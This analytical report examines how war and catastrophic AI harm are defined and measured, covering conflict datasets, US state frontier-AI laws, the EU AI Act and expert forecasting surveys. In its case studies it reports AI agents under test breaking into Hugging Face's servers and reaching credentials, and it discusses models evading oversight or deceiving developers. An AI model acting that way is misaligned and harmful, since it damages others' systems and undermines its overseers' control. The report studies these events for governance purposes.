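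UCDP requires the opposition in a state-based conflict to have a name and a stated aim because it wants to record planned political campaigns, not spontaneous violence. Non-state conflicts don't need a political aim, and the category has included a clash between supporters of two Egyptian football clubs. The threshold is low enough that a single attack can exceed it, as the 1998 Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland did, so the data include many conflicts that never become wars.

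The threshold of 25 deaths is as much a convention as the threshold of 1,000, and it produces odd results for conflicts near it. UCDP records a conflict if 30 people die in battle between June and September, but may not if they die between November and February, because neither calendar year may reach 25. It also records a conflict when a government fights one rebel group and 25 people die, but not when a government fights two groups and 20 people die in each fight.

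UCDP and COW also count different deaths. According to Pettersson's *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (2026), UCDP includes civilians who die in crossfire or bombardment but leaves out deaths from disease and starvation. COW leaves out civilians but includes soldiers who die of disease. If bombing kills 300 soldiers and 900 civilians in a year, UCDP counts 1,200 deaths and records a war, while COW counts 300 and does not. If instead 700 soldiers die in battle and 500 die of disease, COW records a war and UCDP records a minor conflict.

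Critics object both to how COW applies its death threshold and to the use of a fixed threshold. *A deeper look at interstate war data* keeps COW's rules but reports many coding errors in COW's list, and extends the list to wars with as few as 500 battle deaths. The Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research's *Conflict Barometer 2025* (2026) uses five levels instead of a single line between war and peace: disputes, non-violent crises, violent crises, limited wars and wars. A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust for population. A thousand deaths would be about one person in 400 in Iceland and one in 1.4 million in India.

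Finally, classifying a war depends on counting the dead, and governments have reasons to lie about the number. UCDP relies on public sources and normally uses the lower figure when it can't tell which report is more reliable. Pettersson thinks the true number may exceed even UCDP's high estimate but is very unlikely to be below its best estimate. If AI changes how well people can count deaths, comparisons could be misleading. For example, better satellite analysis could raise the recorded number of deaths without any increase in violence.

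### How a threshold can reverse a comparison

Suppose that in one year world A has 40 conflicts with 100 deaths each and one with 10,000. World B has 20 conflicts with 100 deaths each and three with 10,000. The last row of the table assumes that A has one billion people and B has three billion.

| Measure | World A | World B | More violent world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with at least 25 deaths | 41 | 23 | A |
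| Conflicts with at least 1,000 deaths | 1 | 3 | B |
| Share of conflicts that reach 1,000 deaths | 2.4% | 13.0% | B |
| Total deaths | 14,000 | 32,000 | B |
| Deaths per million people | 14 | 10.7 | A |

If AI moved the world from A to B, one forecaster could correctly claim that it had reduced the number of conflicts by 44%, and another that it had tripled the number of wars. This could easily happen, because better intelligence might help settle many small disputes before fighting began, while faster weapons made the rest harder to contain. A forecaster who reported only the drop in conflicts would be correct but would still mislead a government worried mainly about large wars.

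Real conflicts are just as uneven. UCDP's latest counts, published in Uppsala University's June 2026 press release *UCDP*, include 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since its data begin in 1946. Thirteen of them were wars, the most since 1992. Eight of the 65 conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023. About 244,600 people died across UCDP's three categories of violence, including roughly 76,500 in one-sided violence and 14,500 in non-state conflicts. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) gives a figure of about 153,000 deaths in state-based conflicts.

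The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 of these battle-related deaths, or about 62%. Without it, there would have been 64 state-based conflicts instead of 65. The battle figures exclude much of the killing in Sudan. UCDP classes the massacres of civilians after the capture of El Fasher as one-sided violence, and under COW's rules such killings do not count toward a war's severity.

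The threshold also affects the work of Kempkey and colleagues on smaller conflicts and great-power war. They count wars between a great power and a weaker state as non-great-power conflicts, which would include the war in Ukraine if Russia is a great power. Their formula for direct escalation begins with the number of such conflicts per year. If the other factors have the values in the earlier invented example, 65 conflicts a year would lead to a great-power war about once every 308 years, and 13 a year would lead to one about once every 1,538 years.

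The danger can't depend on where UCDP sets its threshold. Large conflicts probably draw in rival powers more often than small ones, so the share of conflicts that involve them, 10% in the example, should rise when the count falls from 65 to 13. But an analyst who combined the count of 65 with a share from a study of major wars would overestimate the risk.

### Whether war has declined

The long dispute about whether war has declined is partly about how to measure it. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has fallen over the long run, and he relies heavily on deaths as a share of population. The 244,600 deaths of 2025 amount to about three per 100,000 people in a world of 8.2 billion, but the same number would have been nearly ten per 100,000 in 1950, when the population was about 2.5 billion.

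War deaths per person are the right measure of the danger to an average person, but a poor measure of how willing governments are to fight, because the rate falls whenever the population of a peaceful country grows. That growth should matter little to a forecast of whether AI will lead two other states into war.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller distinguished how often states start conflicts, given their opportunities to do so, from how likely a conflict is to escalate once it has begun. He accepted that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but he found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow to enormous size. World B also has fewer conflicts, but much more escalation.

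Even the rate at which conflicts start depends on what counts as an opportunity for conflict. Fifty states form 1,225 possible pairs, and 200 states form 19,900. If both have two conflicts a year, the rate per pair is 94% lower with 200 states. But most of the extra pairs could never fight, because they are small countries far apart with nothing to fight over. Counting all of them would make the world look far more peaceful than it had become.

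Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb objected in 2016 that averages from the historical record are unreliable because a few enormous wars account for so much of the killing. Suppose that each year has a 1% chance of a war that kills 50 million people, and that 100,000 people die in war in every other year. The long-run average is about 600,000 deaths a year. But there is a 49% chance of 70 years in a row without such a war, and a historian who studied only those years would put the average at 100,000. The possibility of a long quiet stretch like this is the main difficulty for statistical tests of the long peace since 1945.

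Problems in the data can also produce or hide a trend. PoliSciData, a companion site to political science textbooks, summarises a reanalysis of battle deaths between 1900 and 2002. An earlier article had used COW's figures and found no trend. According to the reanalysis, those figures were not comparable across wars between states, civil wars and colonial wars, and revised estimates showed that the risk of death in battle fell substantially after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. COW used to count the deaths of different groups of people in different kinds of war, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

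These positions can both be true. The average person's risk of dying in battle could have fallen since 1945 even though a new war is as likely as ever to become a catastrophe. The chance of escalation probably matters more for forecasts about AI, because most of the concern is about a few very large wars. Pinker's measure would reflect such a war only after it had happened.

### Wars with AI systems

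Goldstein defines war as any "large-scale, violent, sustained conflict" fought for some goal. He sets no threshold for deaths or duration, which suits his purpose because the bargaining model applies to many kinds of fighting. But the definition is harder to use in a forecast, because "large-scale" might mean 1,000 deaths or a million, and "sustained" might mean a week or a year.

He also notes, citing a 2010 book, that civil wars account for most of today's wars and casualties. Most armed conflicts are still civil, since only eight of UCDP's 65 state-based conflicts in 2025 were between states. But the war in Ukraine, an interstate war, caused most of that year's battle deaths.

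Three hypothetical cases show where the definitions differ.

| Case | COW | UCDP | Goldstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system kills 5,000 civilians in a day without a battle | Not a war | Outside all three categories, unless a government or a named group of people is responsible | Probably not a war, because it is not sustained |
| AI systems sabotage power grids for months and nobody dies | Not a war | Not an armed conflict | A war only if damage to property counts as violence |
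| AI systems fight an army for a year, and only the human side can die | Possibly a war, if at least 1,000 soldiers die | Outside the state-based category as now worded | A war |

COW excludes the 5,000 deaths both because the victims are civilians and because they can't fight back. UCDP would normally treat such an attack as one-sided violence, but the attacker has to be a government or a named "group of people", and an AI system acting alone is neither. If the system acted on a government's orders, UCDP could record the deaths under that government. Whether UCDP counted the deaths would therefore depend on who controlled the system, which investigators might take years to establish.

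The answers could change if the AI system attacked an army that fought back and 5,000 soldiers died in a day. COW has no minimum duration for "sustained" combat, so a one-day battle can count as a war. Goldstein's definition is broader than COW's in most respects, but it would probably exclude a conflict this short.

Any definition based on a death count can miss sabotage that kills nobody. UCDP accepts that a party's first use of armed force may be symbolic and kill nobody, and it defines arms as any material means, including fire and water. But a conflict enters its data only if at least 25 people die in a year, and it is unclear whether malicious software counts as a material means. A scale like HIIK's, which has levels for disputes and non-violent crises, could more easily include such a campaign. Excluding it matters because several months without electricity could do more damage to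 a country than many of the 65 conflicts on UCDP's list.

In the third case, all the deaths are on one side, which in effect raises the threshold. If two human armies each lose 600 soldiers in a year, COW counts 1,200 deaths and classifies the conflict as a war. If one of them loses 600 soldiers fighting robots instead, COW counts only 600 deaths and does not classify it as a war. COW made a similar error in colonial wars when it counted only the state's dead. It corrected that by counting deaths on both sides, but this won't help if one side has no human soldiers.

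Another COW rule works better for AI. COW judges which party is doing most of the fighting by the deaths each party causes, not the deaths it suffers. Sarkees explains that this allows for states that kill with bombs and missiles while losing few of their own people. By the same reasoning, an AI side that lost only machines could still count as a main combatant.

UCDP's wording could also exclude some wars involving AI systems. A state-based conflict requires a stated disagreement over government or territory, but AI systems might fight over computing power or to avoid a shutdown, perhaps without announcing any aim. The opposition organisation in a state-based conflict must also be a group of people, whereas an informally organised group in a non-state conflict can be "any group" without an announced name. Read literally, these definitions would allow UCDP to record a war between AI systems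 and a militia but not one between AI systems and a government. Presumably nobody intended this, and UCDP could change the wording if necessary.

Automation could distort forecasts about wars between states in the same way. Suppose drones replace half the soldiers in a border war, so that it kills 800 people in a year instead of 1,600. COW would no longer list the war, even if the governments were as willing to fight as before. Losing less in a war also narrows the range of settlements that both governments prefer to fighting, so there could be fewer recorded wars even as fighting increases.

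### Who should settle the definition, and when

The definition of war should be fixed before anyone makes a forecast, mainly because people who choose it afterwards know whose forecasts it will favour. Forecasters also can't compare their estimates if each has a different war in mind. If the definition relies on a database, it needs to specify which release to use. UCDP revises past figures every year, and its first total for deaths in organised violence in 2024 was almost 160,000. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) reports that UCDP's 2026 release put that total at 187,000. This revision would change a forecast of more than 170,000 deaths in 2024 from wrong to right.

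Revisions can lower the number of conflicts. Kempkey and colleagues cite 61 state-based conflicts in 2024, the figure in the previous year's data. Rustad reports 65 in 2025, six more than in any earlier year, which suggests that the old record is now 59. Published summaries can also disagree. Rustad's summary gives about 245,000 deaths for 2025, while the abstract of the same paper gives more than 255,000. A usable question therefore has to specify the dataset, the edition and the estimate (low, best or high), and it should also specify a deadline. Correlates of War's *COW War Data, 1816* stops at 2007, so a question that depended on it might not be resolved for a long time.

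Using several thresholds would reveal reversals like the one between worlds A and B. Forecasters might judge that AI lowers a dispute's chance of killing at least 25 people from 40% to 30% but raises its chance of killing at least 1,000 from 4% to 6%. Both figures are useful, since an aid agency may need to prepare for many small conflicts, while a defence ministry may care mainly about the rare large one. Several thresholds also allow a simple consistency check, because a conflict can't be more likely to kill at least 1,000 people than at least 25. However, forecasters would have more work and may answer the fourth version of a question with less care than the first.

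Adding thresholds doesn't resolve disagreements about classification, such as whether an AI system can be a party to a war. Researchers usually settle those case by case. COW treats the fighting in Vietnam as a civil war from 1960, as a civil war with foreign involvement from 1961, and as a war between states from 1965, when the United States began bombing the North. COW generally follows the consensus of specialists on who won a war. Historians can work this way because they aren't grading predictions. A panel ruling on a disputed AI attack would be under much more pressure, particularly if its members had forecast the outcome themselves.

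It is probably best to settle as much as possible in advance and leave only unforeseen cases to a panel. The people who will use a forecast should choose its thresholds, since they know which wars would change their plans, and conflict researchers with no forecast at stake should do the counting. For Goldstein's kind of war, they could start with a rule such as at least 1,000 human deaths, civilian or military, from deliberate attacks over at least 30 days by AI systems that no government or human group controls. They could also publish rulings on awkward cases like the three above before forecasters begin. The numbers in this rule are as arbitrary as COW's, and it excludes sabotage that kills no one, which would need a separate question about economic damage.

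## What counts as catastrophic harm from AI

If AI systems cut off a country's electricity for months and nobody died, neither COW nor UCDP would record a war, but most people would call it a catastrophe. Lawmakers, AI companies and forecasters set very different thresholds for catastrophic harm. In California, 51 deaths can be enough, while one question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey requires more than 800 million deaths.

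### The thresholds in use

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, a term they reserve for general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to a given amount of harm in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

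- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York adopted the same definition when it amended its RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), and Illinois adopted it in SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Both laws take effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

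| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Money | Period | Causal link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident, with no time limit | A frontier model materially contributes, in one of the three listed ways |
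| "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property, with no figure | One incident or malfunction, with no time limit | An AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm |
| "Severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | None stated | None in the definition, but OpenAI tracks only harms that frontier AI makes newly possible |
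| AI catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey | Deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at the start | None | Five years | "Directly caused by AI" |
| Smaller harm event in the same survey | At least 50 deaths | $100 billion | One event before the end of 2050 | "AI-driven" |

These thresholds have different purposes. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) gives early detection of risks as one aim of this rule, which is a good reason to include a single death. OpenAI explains its high bar as a way to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. But it also has a lower bar. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's law and the EU's rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The company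 can therefore truthfully describe the same danger as a systemic risk in one document and as less than severe harm in the other. (The higher bar may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the Preparedness Framework.)

California's threshold changed while the bill was before the legislature. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law requires more than 50, but they must come from a single incident. If a poisoner with an AI system's help killed 60 people in one afternoon, the final law would count the deaths, though the draft would not have. If the poisoner instead killed 120 people one at a time over a year, the draft would have counted the deaths together and the final law might not.

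### The kind of harm and its size

Every definition in the table includes deaths, and all but the 10% question include financial losses. The definitions differ much more on loss of control and damage to institutions.

The three state laws treat evading human control as a way of causing catastrophic harm, not as a harm in itself, so a model that copied itself onto thousands of computers and hurt nobody would fall below the threshold. The EU's list goes furthest beyond deaths and money. It includes harm to the environment, breaches of fundamental rights and, as 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) notes, disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's newer framework also mentions manipulation that undermines democratic processes. The Forecasting Research Institute covers damage to democracy in a separate question about how many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian, so its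 catastrophe forecasts exclude it.

A threshold set in both deaths and money implies a rough exchange rate between them. The state laws pair 50 deaths with $1 billion, or $20 million per death. The survey's smaller event pairs 50 deaths with $100 billion, or $2 billion per death. If OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" mean 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, its rate is $100 million per death. These figures need not represent the value of a life, since a threshold may only mark where each kind of loss becomes exceptional. But Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, is right that choosing thresholds gives someone the authority to decide how lives and money compare, and that companies have so far given little justification for their choices.

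Whether a catastrophe seems likely can depend on how large an event must be to count as one. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of the smaller event by 2050, compared with 1% for the 10% catastrophe if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. One could therefore fairly summarize the same survey as finding an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 either likely or unlikely.

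The 62% forecast also differs from the probability of a catastrophe under the state laws, even though both thresholds involve about 50 deaths. The forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. If an AI system misjudged the load on a power grid and 60 people died in the blackout, the event would meet the survey's definition. It probably would not qualify under the state laws, because the system did not help with a weapon, do anything like a crime or escape human control.

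### The causal link

A definition also has to specify how closely AI must be connected to the harm. Anthropic's original 2023 policy, which Kasirzadeh quotes, counted only devastation that was "directly caused by an AI model" and that would not have occurred without it. The state laws require only that the model materially contributed to the harm. The first version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

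These tests can give different answers about the same event. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, then releases the software himself and disables a hospital network. The model contributed to the harm, but the criminal caused it directly. If he could have bought similar software elsewhere that week, the attack would have happened without the model.

Usually nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, but a comparative forecast can give its probability. Suppose that similar attacks succeed 20% of the time without an AI model and 60% of the time with one. If the model never turns a success into a failure, then of every 60 successful attacks with the model, 20 would have succeeded anyway. The probability that a given success depended on the model is

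(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = 1 − 1/(risk ratio)

where p₁ is the chance of success with the model and p₀ the chance without it. The risk ratio here is 3, so the probability is two thirds. It would be the same if the chances of success were 0.2% and 0.6%, so this is one question about AI and harm that needs no absolute forecast. On a more-likely-than-not standard, the ratio has to exceed 2. What ratio would make a contribution "material" is unclear, because the state laws don't define the word.

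The state laws include a limited test of what would have happened without the AI model. They exclude risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A company can cite a textbook to show that the information was already available, but not a competitor's chatbot. This makes the test stricter than the marginal-risk clauses in some company policies.

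The survey's phrase "directly caused by AI" is hard to apply. If an AI race led to a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity, AI would not have launched the missiles, so the word "directly" seems to exclude the war. Some forecasters nevertheless argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, while others considered the dangers unrelated to AI substantial. Two forecasters who agreed on how likely every event was could still give different probabilities because they interpreted "directly" differently.

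### Three cases

In the first case, someone uses a frontier model to learn how to make a toxic chemical and releases it at a festival, killing 60 people. In the second, hackers use a frontier model in a cyberattack that costs a company and its customers $2 billion.

The third case is a real event from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers, gained full control of at least one, and reached credentials and some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face's early investigation found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets, The Record reported.

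| Case | State laws | EU "serious incident" | OpenAI's "severe harm" | Survey: more than 10% die | Survey: 50 deaths or $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning with 60 deaths | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help that was not public | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cyberattack costing $2 billion | Only if the model acted without meaningful oversight and property losses exceed $1 billion | Probably | No | No | No |
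| Intrusion into Hugging Face | No | Probably not | No | No | No |

The poisoning's 60 deaths are enough to meet the state laws' threshold, but the poisoning counts only if the model gave expert-level help and the chemical qualifies as a weapon. The state laws would not cover the same deaths if the poisoner used a small or old model whose training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's definition would cover even a single death linked indirectly to the AI, but the duty to report applies only to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot may not be one.

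Whether the cyberattack counts as catastrophic harm depends heavily on who directed it. If hackers directed each step, the attack does not fit the state laws' description of a model acting without oversight, however much it cost. If the model ran the attack alone, the type of loss matters. Suppose $600 million of the cost is stolen money and destroyed data, and $1.4 billion is lost sales. The laws count intangible property, but lost sales may not be property. If they are not, only $600 million counts, and the attack is below the threshold.

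The intrusion into Hugging Face fits the state laws' description of an autonomous cyberattack, and arguably their description of a model evading control. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to a test called ExploitGym and were not trying to do damage, but the laws don't require malice for a cyberattack. The intrusion still doesn't qualify as catastrophic, because it killed nobody and the known damage is almost certainly far below $1 billion. California's law requires both that a model do something like carry out an autonomous cyberattack or evade control, and that the incident cause enough harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of that law could mislead a reader because it lists autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from control as alternatives to mass harm, which would make the intrusion count.

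California also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or the harm described in the catastrophic-risk definition. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it is exempt. That exemption might not apply to the agents, because their evaluation tested whether they could exploit security flaws, which is not obviously a test of whether they would deceive OpenAI.

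It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13 and that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19. The monitoring was slow to catch the agents, but that could happen without deception. Outsiders may never learn how the company or the state classified the attack, because California exempts these incident reports from its public-records law.

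The intrusion is probably better evidence of whether companies can control their AI systems than the poisoning would be. It gets no clear "yes" in the table because the definitions are based on the harm done, and this was a near miss.

### Slow and spread-out harm

Critics object that these thresholds fit a sudden disaster and leave out harm that builds up slowly or is spread in small amounts across many people. Kasirzadeh made an early version of this argument in a 2024 analysis of Anthropic's first safety policy. She pointed out that several models could cause a catastrophe together even if each was below the danger threshold. AI could also contribute indirectly, for example by starting an arms race or by spreading misinformation until people stopped trusting democratic institutions. And since nobody had justified the numbers, a company could argue for a higher death threshold to avoid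 stricter rules.

Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twenty times the states' threshold, but they came from many separate crimes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected reported losses in 2031 to be $70 billion if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. Under the state laws, none of that $24 billion difference would be catastrophic harm unless a single incident caused more than $1 billion of it.

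Gradual harm can stay below even the 10% threshold. Suppose AI-related causes killed 1.9% of the people alive each year for 20 years. About 9% of the population would die in any five-year period, so the threshold would never be reached, even though nearly a third of the original population would be dead after 20 years.

The case for defining catastrophic harm narrowly is that companies can measure the harm and governments can enforce the definition. OpenAI focuses on dangers that it can test for and that would cause immediate or irreversible harm. Before releasing a model, a company can test whether it finds security flaws, but has no comparable test for whether it will weaken trust in elections over ten years. Fortune reported that in 2025 OpenAI removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework and said it would address the risk through its terms of service. Including a slow harm in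 a definition evidently doesn't make it measurable. OpenAI's newer framework covers manipulation again, but describes the approach as exploratory and has no capability levels for it like those for cyberattacks and weapons.

Vague definitions also cause legal trouble. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has criticised the EU's definition because the AI Act leaves many of its terms undefined. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's governor complained that the original RAISE Act lacked "adequate specificity" and signed amendments that align it with California's law. Brookings estimates that California's law applies to only about five to eight companies, but it turns their mostly voluntary promises into duties with penalties.

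Defenders of the narrow definitions are right about enforcement, but they overstate how precise those definitions are. The state laws give exact numbers for deaths and dollars but also rely on undefined phrases such as "serious injury", "expert-level assistance" and "meaningful human oversight". In the cyberattack case, the argument would probably be about oversight rather than cost. The laws also set no minimum probability for a "material" risk, so two companies could agree that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 51 people and disagree about whether the law covers that risk.

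Current laws cover some of the gaps that Kasirzadeh identified, although the EU had adopted its AI Act shortly before her paper appeared. The phrases "materially contribute" in the state laws and "directly or indirectly" in the EU Act both cover causes that Anthropic's 2023 wording left out. For example, guidance on the EU rules from Standard Intelligence says an AI system can be responsible for a serious incident if its output contributes to a harmful decision by the organisation using it, even though a person made the final decision. The state laws also partly cover harm from several models, since two models that each supplied half of a weapon recipe might both have contributed materially. Kasirzadeh wanted rules that hold developers accountable for their own risk assessments, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest developers from 2028.

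Her complaint about unexplained numbers still applies. California's law gives many reasons for regulating frontier models but none for setting its thresholds at 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI explains why its threshold is high, but not why it is thousands of deaths rather than hundreds. California will review its definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but the review does not cover the catastrophe thresholds. Agencies in New York and Illinois, by contrast, can recommend any change to the law in their annual reports.

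One threshold is unlikely to serve both sides. The single-incident rule excludes more slow harm than the death count does, so lowering the count from 50 to 10 would not cover ordinary cybercrime. Removing the rule would cover it, but a company can't meet a deadline of days for reporting harm that builds up over years across many companies' products. It seems better to keep the single-incident rule for companies' duties and have governments track slow harms as yearly totals, as the FBI already does for reported cybercrime losses.

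### What incident databases can measure

Yearly totals require someone to collect the incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor, and the European Commission wants the EU's reporting rules to align with it. US state agencies will also produce anonymised summaries of the critical safety incidents they review, starting in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois.

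The number of reports depends on how dangerous AI is, how much people use it, and how often they report what goes wrong. The table shows two hypothetical years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harmful incidents per million uses | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful incidents | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that someone reports | 5% | 10% |
| Reports in the database | 50 | 150 |

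Reports have tripled and harm has risen by 50%, but each use of AI has become half as dangerous. Someone who sees only the number of reports can't tell this apart from a world in which use and the share of harm that gets reported stayed the same and each use became three times as dangerous.

Public attention can quickly change the share of incidents that are reported. In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Axios notes, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. A database that sorted incidents by announcement date would show a sudden increase that summer, even if the intrusions had happened months apart. Reports may also jump in 2027, when new laws in New York and Illinois begin to require them. Anyone who adds up the three states' figures could then count one incident three times.

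Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two databases. If one contains 100 incidents, the other contains 80, and 40 appear in both, then the second contains 40% of the first one's incidents. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is 80/0.4, or 200. This works only if the two databases' coverage is independent. If both rely on the same newspapers, the overlap might be 70, and the estimate would fall to about 114 although the true number has not changed.

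Incident databases are useful for showing that something can happen. One well-documented intrusion establishes that AI agents can break into another company's servers, and a collection of cases can show which safeguards fail most often in the incidents people notice. If the reports are accurate, their total is also a minimum for the number of incidents that occurred.

Counts of very severe events should be less affected by missing reports, because 60 deaths are hard to conceal. But AI's role in the deaths is much easier to miss. Police investigating the festival poisoning might never learn that the killer had used a chatbot, and the deaths would then appear in crime statistics but not in a database of AI incidents.

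Databases with high thresholds also exclude most near misses. Even if California's first summaries contained no critical safety incidents, AI agents could have escaped their tests and taken control of servers dozens of times without hurting anyone.

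## Asking forecasters for conditional and comparative judgments

Researchers can't learn much from incident counts about how likely an AI catastrophe or a great-power war is, so they often ask people for estimates. If they ask each person the right questions, they can get both an absolute and a comparative forecast from the same answers.

### Paired conditional questions

A paired conditional question asks for the probability of an outcome twice, once assuming that something happens and once assuming that it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 6% chance if AI progress is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. The risk ratio is 3. If she also gives fast progress a 30% chance, her overall probability of catastrophe is

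0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 2% = 3.2%

The ratio doesn't depend on the 30%. If she gave fast progress a 10% chance, the overall probability would be 2.4%, and at 60% it would be 4.4%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the comparison but disagree about the overall risk because they give fast progress different probabilities.

As with any conditional forecast, the ratio of 3 does not show that fast progress causes the higher risk. Suppose the risk depends on government oversight and not on the speed of AI progress. The chance of catastrophe is 7% if oversight is weak and 1% if it is strong. Suppose also that oversight is weak in five out of six futures with fast progress and in one out of six with slow progress. The risk given fast progress is then 5/6 × 7% + 1/6 × 1%, or 6%, and the risk given slow progress is 2%. The forecaster's answers would be right, but a treaty that slowed AI without changing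 oversight would leave the risk at 3.2% instead of lowering it to 2%.

A researcher who suspected this could ask about all four combinations of speed and oversight. In this example, the answers would show no difference between fast and slow progress once oversight was fixed. But that doubles the number of conditional questions and only deals with common causes the researcher has thought of.

### The 2026 survey on major risks from AI

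The Forecasting Research Institute asked its questions about AI catastrophe in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The respondents were AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The main question was about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the survey's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

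The experts' medians for 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, a risk ratio of 5. Their medians for 2030 gave a ratio of 12.5. The institute's summary gives medians for the two scenarios only for the experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters and the public would agree on the ratio. For the smaller event by 2050 (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage), the medians were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. But the institute asked for this forecast without scenarios, so these figures don't provide ratios to compare.

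Experts and superforecasters also both gave a 50% chance that the smaller event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035 for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters.

The size of a ratio also depends on how broadly the question defines the outcome. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If the risk from AI is 2%, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves a little under 5% for other causes. On these rough figures, rapid progress multiplies the risk of an AI catastrophe by five but the risk of any catastrophe by a little more than two.

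These calculations treat medians as if they were one person's answers, which can go badly wrong. Suppose three experts give these forecasts:

| Expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| B | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| C | 8% | 12% | 1.5 |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 1.5 |

The ratio of the two medians is 5, but the median of the three ratios is 1.5, and nobody in the group believes that rapid progress makes catastrophe five times as likely. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating each person's ratio first, as the institute did for AI's share of the total risk. They can also use geometric means, since the ratio of two geometric means always equals the geometric mean of the individual ratios (about 2.5 here). A median also hides how far people disagree. Across all questions LEAP had asked by late 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy,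 Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

The 2030 ratio of 12.5 has another weakness, because the condition and the outcome cover the same years. A catastrophe in 2028 that killed a tenth of humanity would probably slow AI research, so a future that had been heading for rapid progress might count as a slow one. Some of the danger of rapid progress would then appear under the slow scenario.

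To get an overall probability, the institute would also need to know how likely each scenario is, and LEAP's earlier question about this did not ask for a probability. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities. An expected share of 23% might mean a 23% chance that everyone picks the rapid scenario, or near certainty that about a quarter of the panel will pick it whatever happens. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then reworded its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". That is a fair correction, but it leaves the 10% and 2% without proper weights. (There is also a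 moderate scenario between them.)

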